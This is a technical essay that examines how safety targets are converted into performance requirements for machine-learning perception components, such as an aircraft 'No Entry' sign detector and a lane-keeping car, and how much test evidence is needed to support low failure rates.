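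Two papers from 2025 attempt the whole conversion from a system's safety target to the required performance of its machine-learning component. Pai does it for the aircraft system that warns taxiing pilots of "No Entry" signs. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) does it for a car that keeps itself in its lane.

### From severity to a limit per sign

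In Pai's system, a camera on the aircraft sends images to a neural network, ordinary code combines the network's outputs over several images, and a controller passes a warning to the cockpit. Pai adapted the design and its failure budgets from a 2024 case study by Dmitriev, Rhein and Beller. Their system could also brake the aircraft, but Pai covers only the warning.

The limit for the machine-learning component comes from four steps:

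1. Pilots are supposed to see the sign themselves, and the warning is an extra safeguard in case they are distracted. A failed warning therefore counts as "minor", which allows a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour.
2. An average flight lasts four hours, so this amounts to 4 × 10⁻³ per flight.
3. A fault tree divides the budget among the parts of the system and gives the component 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, a tenth of the total.
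4. An aircraft passes two such signs per flight on average, so the component may fail to confirm at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of them, or 2 in 10,000.

Pai calls the last figure a limit per taxi operation, but halving the budget because there are two signs makes sense only if the limit applies to each sign.

A fault tree is a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to its causes. If any one of several causes can produce the event, engineers add their probabilities, which is approximately correct when the probabilities are small. If all the causes must occur together, engineers multiply the probabilities, provided the causes are independent. Pai's design has a single chain from camera to cockpit, so a failure anywhere in it is enough to spoil the warning. The allowed probability of failure is therefore divided among the machine-learning component, the cockpit warning system, the controller and other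 hardware.

Pai also corrects the earlier tree, which treated a missing warning as the loss of the warning function. A warning can be missing even when every part of the system is working, because the network did not recognise the sign. The corrected tree therefore lists both missing and unnecessary warnings as malfunctions.

The "minor" rating depends on the pilots seeing the sign themselves. Low sun can hide a sign from the pilots and the camera at the same time, so the warning may be least reliable when the crew most need it. The tree covers only the warning system and does not include this common cause. If it were frequent, the rating would need to be reassessed.

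### From a limit per sign to a limit per image

The component examines 12 successive images and confirms the sign if the network detected it in at least 6 of them, consecutive or not. If the network misses the sign in 7 or more, there is no warning.

Pai takes the number 12 from the earlier study, but a rough calculation shows where it could come from. The component must detect signs from up to 85 metres away. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots (15.4 m/s), the aircraft covers 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction time and another 20 metres while braking at 6 m/s². That leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for the component to confirm the sign, enough for 12 images at ten per second.

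Let p be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image. If p is the same for every image and each miss is independent of the others, the number of misses follows the binomial distribution:

P(not confirmed) = the sum over i from 7 to 12 of C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images are misses. Pai chose p = 0.1. The term for exactly seven misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, and the remaining terms bring the total to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the permitted 2 × 10⁻⁴. The total would reach that limit at p = 0.124, so a requirement of 0.1 leaves some margin for the difference between test data and real use. The network therefore needs a recall of at least 0.9 on test images that contain a sign.

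A more lenient confirmation rule would allow a worse network, but it would also cause more unnecessary warnings. Suppose that the network mistakes some other sign for a "No Entry" sign in 20 per cent of images. The same formula gives:

| Detections needed out of 12 | Highest miss rate per image | Unnecessary warnings for the other sign |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.083 | 0.4% |
| 6 | 0.124 | 1.9% |
| 5 | 0.172 | 7.3% |

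Pai's derivation omits the last column by assuming that there are no objects the network could mistake for the sign. But missing and unnecessary warnings share a budget in the corrected fault tree, and Pai acknowledges that the present limits are therefore too optimistic. Dmitriev and colleagues had chosen the rule of 5 detections with a miss rate of 0.19. By the binomial formula, this combination leaves 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ of signs unconfirmed, which is twice the limit.

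One of Pai's other requirements limits the share of misses among the 12 images to 0.187, the expected share plus one standard deviation. This doesn't fit the confirmation rule, which allows six misses, because three misses (a share of 0.25) already exceed the limit. A network with p = 0.1 would exceed it for 11 per cent of signs, even if its misses were independent. The limit could work as a warning threshold, but not as a condition that every set of 12 images must meet.

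### How much the independence assumption contributes

The same network can have very different targets in different uses. The TUM Institute of Flight System Dynamics in Munich describes a runway-sign network that could announce signs to a pilot, stop the aircraft at a "do not enter" sign unless the pilot overrides it, or help an uncrewed aircraft move on the ground. It assigns these uses assurance levels D, C, and A or B, which correspond to minor, major, and catastrophic or hazardous effects. If Pai's fault tree and confirmation rule stayed the same, the limits would be:

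| Severity | Limit per flight hour | Limit per sign | Highest miss rate per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.124 |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.061 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.031 |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.016 |

From the first row to the last, the target becomes a million times stricter, but the permitted miss rate falls only by a factor of eight. By this calculation, a network that misses one image in 63 would be good enough to prevent catastrophes. Nearly all the safety comes from assuming that seven separate misses are very unlikely to coincide.

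That assumption is doubtful for images taken a tenth of a second apart. The aircraft moves only about 1.5 metres between them, and a sign that is faded or half covered by snow in one image is still faded or covered in the next. Even if misses of the same sign were independent of each other, some signs would be harder to detect than others. The following three networks all have a miss rate of 0.1 per image:

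| How the misses are distributed | Signs not confirmed | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Every image has the same independent chance of a miss | 0.00005 | A quarter |
| The network misses a tenth of signs in half of their images, and the rest in 5.6% | 0.039 | 190 times |
| The network misses a tenth of signs in all 12 images and never misses the others | 0.1 | 500 times |

All three would get the same recall in an image-by-image test. The third would leave crews without a warning at one sign in ten.

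A limit on the per-image miss rate also limits how many signs can go unconfirmed, even with no assumption about dependence between misses. Ten thousand signs produce 120,000 images, so a miss rate of 0.1 means 12,000 missed images. Each unconfirmed sign has at least seven missed images, so at most 1,714 signs, or 17 per cent, can go unconfirmed. To guarantee the target of 2 signs in 10,000 this way, the miss rate could be at most 14 images in 120,000, or about 0.00012. The permitted miss rate is therefore 0.124 if misses are independent and about a thousand times lower if nothing is known about how they cluster.

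### What Pai's reply leaves of the per-image limit

Pai accepts that successive images are correlated, so the network's answers are not independent, but argues that the derivation assumes independence only to set the requirements, not to check whether a component meets them. Engineers must test the finished component on realistic data that includes these correlations, and check it against every requirement, including the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ unconfirmed signs. For example, a network that misses a tenth of signs in all 12 images would pass the per-image test but fail the per-sign test.

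The procedure is safe only because of the per-sign test. Pai writes that the requirements meet the safety target "by construction". That is true of the per-sign limit, which is the target itself, but it is true of the per-image limit only if misses are independent.

A per-image miss rate of 0.1 is neither enough for safety nor necessary for it. The paper also argues that limits derived from random behaviour are the minimum a component must achieve, because random behaviour lies between perfect and consistently wrong behaviour. But suppose a network misses every sign in the first six images, when the sign is far away and small, and detects it in the last six. Its miss rate is 0.5, five times what Pai allows, yet the component confirms every sign.

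The figure is still useful during design, before a team has test data on whole approaches to signs, as a rough estimate of how good the network must be if its misses are scattered. If the measured rate is 0.3, the team must improve the network, change the confirmation rule or show that the misses fall mainly on distant signs.

Engineers could make the estimate more realistic by setting a separate limit on signs that the network misses every time. If h is the share of such signs, and the network misses 10 per cent of images of the others independently, then:

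P(not confirmed) = h + (1 − h) × 5.0 × 10⁻⁵

To keep this below 2 × 10⁻⁴, h must be at most 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, or 3 signs in 20,000. A few persistently missed signs therefore matter more than thousands of scattered misses. Developers need test data from many thousands of different signs or approaches, however many images they already have, because twelve images of one sign count as a single trial.

### A requirement that includes time

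Shahbeigi and colleagues, at the University of York, studied a car that centres itself in its lane on a US highway. A neural network finds the lane markings in camera images, a tracker estimates how far the car is from the centre of the lane, and a controller steers. The car travels at a constant 31 m/s (112 km/h). It is 1.8 metres wide and the lane is 3.7 metres wide, so when perfectly centred it has 0.95 metres to spare on each side.

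Their safety target is that the car must stay within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour. From this they derive two requirements for perception as a whole:

- The error in the car's estimated sideways position must not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 successive frames, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.
- When current detections are missing, the tracker must not rely on earlier ones for more than 0.94 seconds.

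Elsewhere, the paper equates 0.94 seconds with 94 inputs, which implies 100 images per second. At that rate, the 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, during which the car travels 44 metres. Unlike a limit on average recall, the first requirement distinguishes a brief error from one that lasts long enough to steer the car out of its lane.

Shahbeigi and colleagues argue that ordinary templates for writing requirements cannot express this for a trained model. A typical requirement in one such template, EARS, would be that when lane markings are visible, the detector shall send their positions to the tracker. It doesn't state how accurate the positions must be or how often they may be wrong. They propose a fuller syntax, which would look like this for Pai's sign detector:

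| Element | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The operating conditions covered | Taxiways in dry daylight |
| Condition | When the requirement applies | A "No Entry" sign is within 85 metres |
| Metric | The quantity to measure | Number of detections |
| Relation and acceptance criterion | The limit | At least 6 |
| Input number | The inputs over which to measure it | 12 successive images |
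| Probability of failure | How often the component may violate the limit | 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign |
| Confidence | How certain the evidence must be | 95 per cent |

The "input number" makes the requirement robust to dependence between misses, because an engineer testing it must count whole sets of 12 images, and misses in the same set are counted together. The meaning of "confidence" is less settled. Shahbeigi and colleagues describe it both as how often a condition must hold and as a reflection of uncertainty about the requirement, and leave the details to later work. These are different quantities, because engineers can be 95 per cent confident that a detector works 99.9 per cent of the time.

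The context is a partial operational domain (POD), a subset of the operational design domain. Engineers begin with one POD, such as a highway in sunshine, and set the performance requirements for it. They then change one relevant attribute at a time, for instance from sun to rain, until the PODs together cover the whole domain. They can leave out attributes that are unlikely to affect the model, such as air temperature, but must record each omission.

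If a component meets the same failure limit in every POD, it also meets that limit overall, regardless of how often each POD occurs. Engineers then don't need an operational profile, although meeting the limit in the hardest POD may be very difficult. They must also check which combinations of conditions they add when they merge the PODs into one tree. If the tree lists sun and rain under "weather" and day and night under "light", it includes rain at night, even though there may be no POD that covered it.

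### From 10⁻⁸ per hour to an accuracy of 0.889

Developers train and test a model with simpler measures, so Shahbeigi and colleagues translate the component's requirements into four limits for the model. The first is an accuracy of at least 0.889. Accuracy is the share of all outputs that are right, including correct reports that no marking is present.

To derive the required performance, they set the probability of a failure lasting 143 frames to be below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Because errors on successive frames are related, they assume that the failure probability grows by a factor of 1.05 per frame. They state that the initial failure rate can therefore be at most 0.027, or an accuracy of at least 0.973.

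The figure of 0.027 doesn't follow from the plainest reading of this model. If the failure probability starts at P and grows by 5 per cent per frame, it reaches P × 1.05¹⁴³, or about 1,070 × P. To keep that below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, P must be below 5.6 × 10⁻¹³. One does get 0.027 by multiplying 143 probabilities together, each 5 per cent larger than the one before. But those "probabilities" exceed 1 after about 75 frames and reach about 28 by the last frame, which is impossible. Capping them at 1 changes the answer again:

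| Assumption about successive frames | Highest failure rate per frame |
|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 0.86 |
| The 143 growing probabilities multiply, with none above 1 | 0.24 |
| The same without the cap, which gives the published figure | 0.027 |
| A single probability grows over 143 frames | 5.6 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Every failure, once it begins, lasts 143 frames | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The limits range from nearly nine wrong frames in ten to fewer than one in a trillion. Dependence between frames therefore largely determines the limit, but the paper gives no measurements to support the growth factor of 1.05. A team could estimate the dependence from recorded drives by measuring how long the detector's errors last.

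Another problem is that the safety target and the perception requirement are probabilities per hour, while the calculation concerns a run of 143 frames and includes no step to convert between the two. An hour contains about 2,500 such runs. If each could fail with a probability of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, the hourly probability could reach 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, about 320 times the perception limit of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹. If 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ is already an hourly figure, the limit for each run must be much lower.

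Shahbeigi and colleagues then relax the required accuracy from 0.973 to 0.889, which roughly quadruples the permitted failure rate, from 0.027 to 0.111. They say they balanced the first figure against "architectural mitigations and offline validation results", but name neither the mitigations nor the results. To justify the change, they would have to show that another part of the car corrects about three-quarters of the wrong frames.

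They treat systematic failures separately. A blind spot in the model can cause an error that is certain to persist, so they require developers to eliminate such failures and to repeat the safety process if validation reveals a reproducible one. This is sensible when the model fails on a whole class of inputs, such as all worn yellow markings. Taken literally, though, the requirement would rule out any model with an accuracy below 1, because a fixed model repeats every error when given the same image.

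### Recall, precision and position

For the limits on recall and precision, Shahbeigi and colleagues treat frames as independent. The component must not go 94 successive frames without a detection, and they conclude that at most 0.798 of frames may lack one. This is the value of p for which p⁹⁴ = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The multiplication that produced 0.027 would give only 0.083 for 94 frames. They thus assume growing dependence for one limit and complete independence for another, although both concern the same network and video.

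The limit of 0.798 also covers frames in which the model correctly reports nothing because the road has no visible marking. The tracker loses information in these frames, but a better model would not prevent this.

The paper derives a required recall above 0.910 and a required precision above 0.995 from these limits of 0.798 and 0.027. The two limits alone don't require figures that high. At least 0.202 of frames must contain a detection, and at most 0.027 may be wrong. If all the errors are misses, recall can be as low as 0.202 / (0.202 + 0.027), or 0.882. If they are all false detections, precision can be as low as (0.202 − 0.027) / 0.202, or 0.866. The paper's recall and precision requirements are stricter, which is safer, but it does not explain how it derives them.

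The published figures are also inconsistent. A model that just meets the recall and precision limits has an accuracy of at least 0.906, whatever share of frames contains a marking, so the separate requirement of 0.889 is redundant. But such a model can be wrong in 9.4 per cent of frames, more than three times the 2.7 per cent from which the recall and precision limits were supposed to follow.

The fourth limit requires the mean squared error in the position of correctly detected markings to be below 0.66 metres, to match the perception requirement. But mean squared error is measured in square metres, because it averages the squares of the errors. If the intended limit is 0.66 square metres, it allows a typical error of 0.81 metres, which is already more than the 0.66 metres allowed for the car's position. Keeping the typical error below 0.66 metres would require a limit of 0.44 square metres.

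Even with the units corrected, an average can hide the dangerous cases. A model that is perfect in nine frames out of ten and 2 metres off in the tenth has a mean squared error of 0.4 square metres. The tracker may smooth out the bad frames if they are scattered, but 143 in a row could take the car out of its lane. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026) proposes using the exceedance rate, the share of outputs whose error is above a threshold, which would be closer to the requirement. With a threshold of 0.66 metres, the example has an exceedance rate of 10 per cent, but engineers would still have to count how many of those frames are consecutive. Dalla Corte, whose master's thesis was a collaboration with the helicopter maker Leonardo, lists converting the rate to a failure probability per flight hour as future work.

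Shahbeigi and colleagues, citing a lack of space, defer the full derivations to a follow-up paper. That paper may fill some of these gaps, but it does not appear to have been published by early October 2026. Until it is published, the four limits are examples of the form that requirements could take, and engineers should not adopt them as safe values for a lane detector.

### What a traceable figure requires

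The York paper includes a table that links every requirement to the one above it and to a paragraph of justification. These links help engineers find what else to revise when a requirement changes. But a link between two numbers doesn't show that one follows from the other. A reader must be able to repeat the calculation to confirm that.

In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a report for the British Standards Institution, Hawkins (2025) derives a requirement for stop-sign detection from a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. Taking into account how many signs a car will meet and how many images of each it receives, he requires the component to detect signs within 80 metres in 95 per cent of frames. The report gives neither the permissible number of misses nor the arithmetic that leads to 95 per cent. As with Pai's signs, the 5 per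 cent of frames in which detection fails could be one frame in twenty for every sign, or every frame for one sign in twenty.

Hawkins then replaces this requirement, along with limits on false detections and position errors, with a mean average precision of at least 0.90. A detector that finds the sign in 90 per cent of frames and makes no false detections can score 0.90 while missing twice as many frames as the original recall requirement allows. Hawkins states that engineers must justify the threshold against all three original requirements, but a threshold of 0.90 would fail that check for recall.

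The errors in these derivations suggest that every figure needs a unit, such as per hour, per sign or per frame, and that the derivation must show each conversion. Pai's conversion from flights to signs is easy to follow and shows that an airport with six signs on a route would need a stricter limit than one with two. The derivation must also state how it treats dependence between frames and, where possible, support that treatment with measurements.

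Most importantly, meeting the lower-level requirements must be enough to meet the one above. Engineers can test this by looking for a hypothetical model that meets every lower-level requirement but still violates the safety target. For Pai's per-image limit, one example is the network that never detects a tenth of the signs. For the lane detector, it could be a model that is right in 95 per cent of frames but loses the markings for several seconds at every motorway exit. If engineers find such a model, they can add a requirement that excludes it, or keep the higher-level requirement and test it directly, as Pai does with the per-sign limit.

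### Deriving a limit or accepting the best model

Developers can instead train the best model that the available data and computing power allow, measure its failure rate, and then decide whether to use it. One advantage is that a measured rate describes a real component, whereas a derived limit may depend on a growth factor that nobody has checked. A fixed limit also gives developers little reason to improve a model once it passes.

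But the best available model may not be safe enough. Suppose the best sign detector that anyone can build fails to confirm 1 sign in 1,000 in realistic tests on whole approaches. That failure rate is five times what Pai's target allows for the intended use, so something other than the detector has to change. Without a target, the developers might reasonably call the same result excellent.

Often that will be the system rather than the model. If the aircraft taxied at 20 knots instead of 30, it would travel about 40 metres instead of 66 while the pilot reacted and braked. The component could then recognise the sign as late as 40 metres away, where it would look larger, and would have 4.4 seconds to do so instead of 1.2. This would help with signs that the network misses only at a distance, but not with those it never recognises. For these, the designers could add a second source of information,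 such as an airport map showing the aircraft's position. Working down from the target also exposes failures that a model's score would not. In a 2026 FAA report on a system that aligns an aircraft with the runway, Paul, Prince and colleagues use safety assessments at several levels to identify failure conditions that arise from machine learning itself.

Developers can combine the two approaches if they set the limit before comparing models. In Hawkins's example, they train many candidate models, discard those that fail the requirements, and choose from the rest the one with the best trade-off between misses and false alarms. If the limit doesn't come first, developers can lower it to fit the test results, as may have happened when Shahbeigi and colleagues used offline validation results to relax the accuracy requirement. If no candidate passes, engineers can revise the limit, but they should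 do so by changing the fault tree, for instance by adding a second sensor and recalculating the component's share of the budget.

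## How much test evidence a performance claim needs

If a team tests Pai's sign detector at 1,000 signs and it confirms every one, its measured failure rate is zero. But a detector that fails at 1 sign in 1,000 would have a 37 per cent chance of the same result. A safety claim therefore needs a justified upper limit on the failure rate, which is the highest rate still reasonably compatible with the test. For 1,000 signs without a failure, that limit is about 3 in 1,000, or 15 times the permitted 2 in 10,000.

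### The zero-failure rule

If a component fails with probability p at each encounter, and the encounters are independent, the probability of n encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, engineers choose n so that a component at the limit would pass by luck at most 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The last step works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Supporting a limit of 2 in 10,000 therefore takes about 15,000 signs, or 7,500 flights at two signs per flight, which a small fleet could complete in months. Showing that the York lane-keeping target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour is met takes 300 million hours, or 1,000 cars driving day and night for 34 years.

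A test plan can allow some failures, but it then needs more encounters:

| Failures allowed | Signs needed for a limit of 2 in 10,000 | Highest measured rate that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 23,700 | 0.4 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 31,500 | 0.6 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 84,800 | 1.2 in 10,000 |

Engineers must choose the row before the test. If they extend the test after each failure until the results fit some row, an unacceptable component has more than a 5 per cent chance of passing.

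Good components often fail the strictest version of the test, which allows no failures. A detector with half the permitted failure rate has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 15,000 signs without a failure. For a 90 per cent chance, its failure rate must be about 1/28 of the permitted rate.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the "95 per cent" means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, a test would have at most a 5 per cent chance of producing no failures. It does not mean that the component has a 95 per cent probability of meeting the limit, because that probability also depends on how likely the component was to meet it before the test.

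### Why testing alone cannot show very low rates

Two papers from 1993 describe the problem for conventional software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight, so its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. Testers would on average have to run one copy for 1.14 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to see one failure.

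*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the probability that a program that has run for t hours without a failure will run for another s hours without one. For an observer with no earlier knowledge of the program, this probability is t / (t + s). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50 per cent chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 10 per cent chance of lasting another 9,000.

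Butler and Finelli used published failure data for six programs to extrapolate how reliability improves as engineers find and fix faults. Even if the programs handled ten inputs a second and the trend continued down to the target, the last bug that developers had to remove would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear, depending on the program.

A good record with earlier products does not supply the missing evidence either. If n products from the same development process have all met their target, and the observer began with no opinion, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next one will meet it at (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8 per cent chance that the next product will miss the target. Few developers could show that ten earlier products had met a target of 10⁻⁹.

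Redundancy may help, but engineers can't assume that redundant components fail independently. If three versions of a program vote on each output, and each fails independently once in 10,000 hours, two of them will fail together only about 3 times in 100 million hours. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts, partly because some inputs are hard for every version. A camera and a radar may share fewer hard inputs than two programs do, but engineers would still have to measure how often both miss the same person. Butler and Finelli point out that detecting a joint failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour would take over 1,000 years of testing.

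Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible. They reject the reading, common among later writers, that the 1993 papers set a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴ failures per demand. They add that cheap computing now permits far longer simulated tests, where the main doubts concern the simulation itself and the method for judging whether each output was right. Trained models have a similar problem. A network can process recorded images much faster than a camera takes them, but somebody must first film and label 15,000 different signs.

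### Hoeffding's inequality

A requirement that permits many failures, such as Pai's miss rate of 0.1 per image, calls for a different calculation. Misses are certain to occur, so engineers need to know how far the measured rate may be from the true one. Hoeffding's inequality answers this for any n independent samples:

P(|true rate − measured rate| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Here ε is the tolerance. If δ is the acceptable probability of exceeding it, then:

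n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Pai requires a measured miss rate of at most 0.1, while the binomial calculation for 12 images would permit a true rate of 0.124. He takes half the difference as the tolerance, so ε = 0.012, and sets δ = 0.001. This gives n ≥ 7.601 / 0.000288, or 26,393 images. A network that just passes on that many independent images has a true miss rate of at most 0.112, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of error.

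The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the tolerance, so using the whole difference of 0.024 as the tolerance would reduce it to about 6,600 images. The inequality is also conservative because it allows for the largest possible spread of results, which occurs at a rate of 0.5. Pai notes that engineers can instead use the normal approximation to the binomial if its assumptions hold. For a rate of 0.1, this gives about 6,800 images with the original tolerance and error probability.

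Hoeffding's inequality is a poor choice for rare failures. To support a limit of 2 in 10,000 with no observed failures and δ = 0.001, it requires 95 million signs, while the zero-failure rule requires about 34,500.

### What twelve images of one sign are worth

All these sample sizes refer to independent samples, and images taken a tenth of a second apart are not independent. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size:

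effective size = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

N is the total number of images, m is the number of images of each sign, and ρ is the correlation between the errors on any two images of the same sign. With 12 images per sign and a correlation of 0.5, the 26,393 images are worth 26,393 / 6.5, or about 4,060 independent ones. The table shows what this does to the upper limit when the measured miss rate is 0.1:

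| Correlation between errors | Effective number of images | Upper limit on the true miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26,393 | 0.112 |
| 0.1 | 12,568 | 0.117 |
| 0.5 | 4,060 | 0.131 |
| 1 | 2,199 | 0.142 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the test no longer supports the required 0.124. The two middle rows are approximations because the formula corrects only for the spread of the measured rate. The last row counts each sign as one sample, so it is valid for any correlation if the signs are independent of each other.

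Filming each sign for longer helps very little. With a correlation of 0.5, any number of images of one sign provides less evidence than two independent images. To make up for the lost evidence at 12 images per sign, the team would need about 14,300 different signs instead of 2,200.

Failures can also be dependent across approaches. Fifteen thousand approaches to the same 20 signs would be good evidence about those signs but weak evidence about the next airport, where the signs may be older or partly hidden by grass. Engineers should therefore measure sample size in the largest unit within which failures tend to occur together, which may be an airport or a snowstorm.

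### Adding what engineers already know

The zero-failure rule uses only the test results, while Bayesian inference also uses what engineers knew beforehand. They state a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and then give more weight to the rates that make the test results likely. But few people can justify a complete distribution, and when a test produces no failures, the choice of distribution can largely determine the answer.

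Conservative Bayesian inference requires engineers to state only the beliefs they can defend, such as 90 per cent confidence that the component meets some goal. The method then finds the distribution that fits those beliefs but supports the claim least. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) earlier applied a similar approach to a single claim by an expert.

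Zhao and colleagues apply the method to self-driving cars. In 2013, human drivers in the US had 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ fatal events per mile. Suppose a company wants to show that its cars are at least as safe, and is 90 per cent confident before road testing that they are 100 times safer. If p is the human rate and g is the goal of one hundredth of it, the least favourable distribution puts the 90 per cent at g and the other 10 per cent just above p. After n miles without a fatality:

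confidence in the claim = 0.9(1 − g)ⁿ / [0.9(1 − g)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − p)ⁿ]

This reaches 95 per cent after 69 million miles. The same formula can be applied to the sign detector, with a goal of 2 failures in a million:

| Starting point | Miles without a fatality | Signs without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-failure rule | 275 million | 15,000 |
| 90% confident that the goal is met | 69 million | 3,800 |
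| 10% confident that the goal is met | 476 million | 26,000 |

The saving comes entirely from the initial confidence, so the engineers must be able to defend that confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from simple safety subsystems that contain no machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. A trained model gives less reason for such confidence. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) note in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* how easily engineers can find its failures. A team that has already seen its detector miss signs would struggle to justify 90 per cent confidence in a rate of 2 failures per million.

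A single fatality greatly increases the test mileage this method requires. To support a limit of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ fatal events per mile, the company would need about 190 million miles without a fatality, but 3.88 billion with one. The company's stated beliefs allow the rate to be as low as 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. A cautious assessor must therefore consider the possibility that a safe car would almost never have a fatal crash, which would make one such crash strong evidence that this car is unsafe.

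Discarding details about a failure can make the conclusion too optimistic. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a monitor that either allows a car's planned action or intervenes. They suppose that it fails once after a long faultless run. If the assessor knows only that it failed, a finite number of further successes restores 95 per cent confidence, but if the assessor also knows that the failure was a false alarm, further successes may never be enough. This is because the assessor's stated beliefs allow for a good monitor whose rare failures are all misses, and a false alarm rules that monitor out.

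The need for an infinite test comes from an extreme prior, and it disappears if engineers can justify a small minimum rate for each type of failure. The advice to record whether each failure was a miss or a false alarm is still sound. Salako and Muhammad describe their targets as illustrative, and their examples are calculations, not results from a real monitor.

These models usually assume that outputs are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) relaxes this assumption by adding a second unknown, the probability that one failure directly follows another. For the sign detector, that would be the chance of missing the sign again in the next image.

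### Three other ways to support an upper limit

Dong, Huang and colleagues combine the operational profile with local robustness, which is how reliably a model gives the right answer for small variations of an input. They estimate a failure rate for each small cell of similar inputs and weight it by how often inputs from that cell occur in use, as Zhao, Huang and colleagues do. One labelled image can support many tests, because slightly altered copies need no new labels.

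This assumes that all inputs in a cell have the same correct answer and that the estimated frequencies are right. Altered copies also provide no evidence about kinds of sign missing from the data. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found a weighted error rate of 3.7 per cent for handwritten digits, which is 185 times the limit of 2 in 10,000. Their experiment is therefore weak evidence that such estimates are accurate for rare failures.

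Conformal prediction attaches a guarantee to a model's answers. Pai cites Scheerer, Take and Klamroth (2024), who use it to derive lower bounds on the reliability of neural networks. In its simplest form, engineers set aside n labelled examples and score how badly the model's output fits the correct answer for each. For a new input, the component reports every answer whose score is no worse than the worst of those n. If the new input comes from the same source as the examples, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to hold any rank among the n + 1 scores. The reported set therefore contains the correct answer with probability at least n / (n + 1).

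For a failure rate of 2 in 10,000, this takes 4,999 examples, about a third of the number that the zero-failure rule requires. But the guarantee holds only on average over all the sets of examples that engineers might have drawn. For any one set of 4,999, the true failure rate has a 37 per cent chance of exceeding the limit. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes about 15,000 examples, as many as the zero-failure rule requires.

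The guarantee holds for any model, even a poor one, because a poor model produces larger sets. A set that contains both "sign" and "no sign" is always correct but does not help a pilot. The method also assumes that the order of the examples and the new input does not matter. This assumption fails for successive video frames, and for a model tested in summer and then used in winter.

Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) examine how to decide whether a component meets a requirement when the evidence is uncertain. Pai describes the requirement as part of a contract in which the component must reach a stated performance as long as its inputs meet stated assumptions. They evaluate the contract with subjective logic, which CUBICS also uses to separate belief from uncertainty.

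In an example from Fraunhofer IKS, a model recognises 470 of 480 signs. Its measured recall of 0.979 meets a requirement of 0.97. But if engineers treat the true recall as uncertain, with every value initially equally likely, the results give only about 85 per cent confidence that it exceeds 0.97. A team that needs 95 per cent confidence must collect more data or improve the model. The calculation still treats each sign as an independent trial. According to Pai, the three researchers suggest that their approach could also help to set suitable targets but do not explain how.

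### Reusing test data and retraining

If developers retrain a model on the test images it missed, the test data are no longer new to it. A better score on the same test then shows mainly that the model has learned those images.

Developers can reuse a test set a limited number of times if they learn very little from each test. Suppose they may submit ten versions and are told only "pass" or "fail" each time. Each result can lead to one of two next versions, so at most 1,023 different versions can arise. To keep the overall error probability at 0.001, engineers divide it among all of these, which raises the sample size in Hoeffding's inequality from 26,393 to about 50,500. Ten rounds therefore need less than twice as much data as one. If the developers see the individual errors, this calculation no longer applies and they need a new test set.

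Testing every version on fresh data does not remove the problem if the team keeps only the best result. Suppose 14 versions all have a failure rate exactly at the limit, and the team runs a separate zero-failure test on each. The chance that at least one version passes is 51 per cent.

Retraining also raises the question of how much an old test still counts. Zhao and colleagues extend their example to a car that has driven 69 million miles without a fatality and then receives an update. The extra miles depend on how sure the company is that the new version is no worse:

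| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a fatality |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

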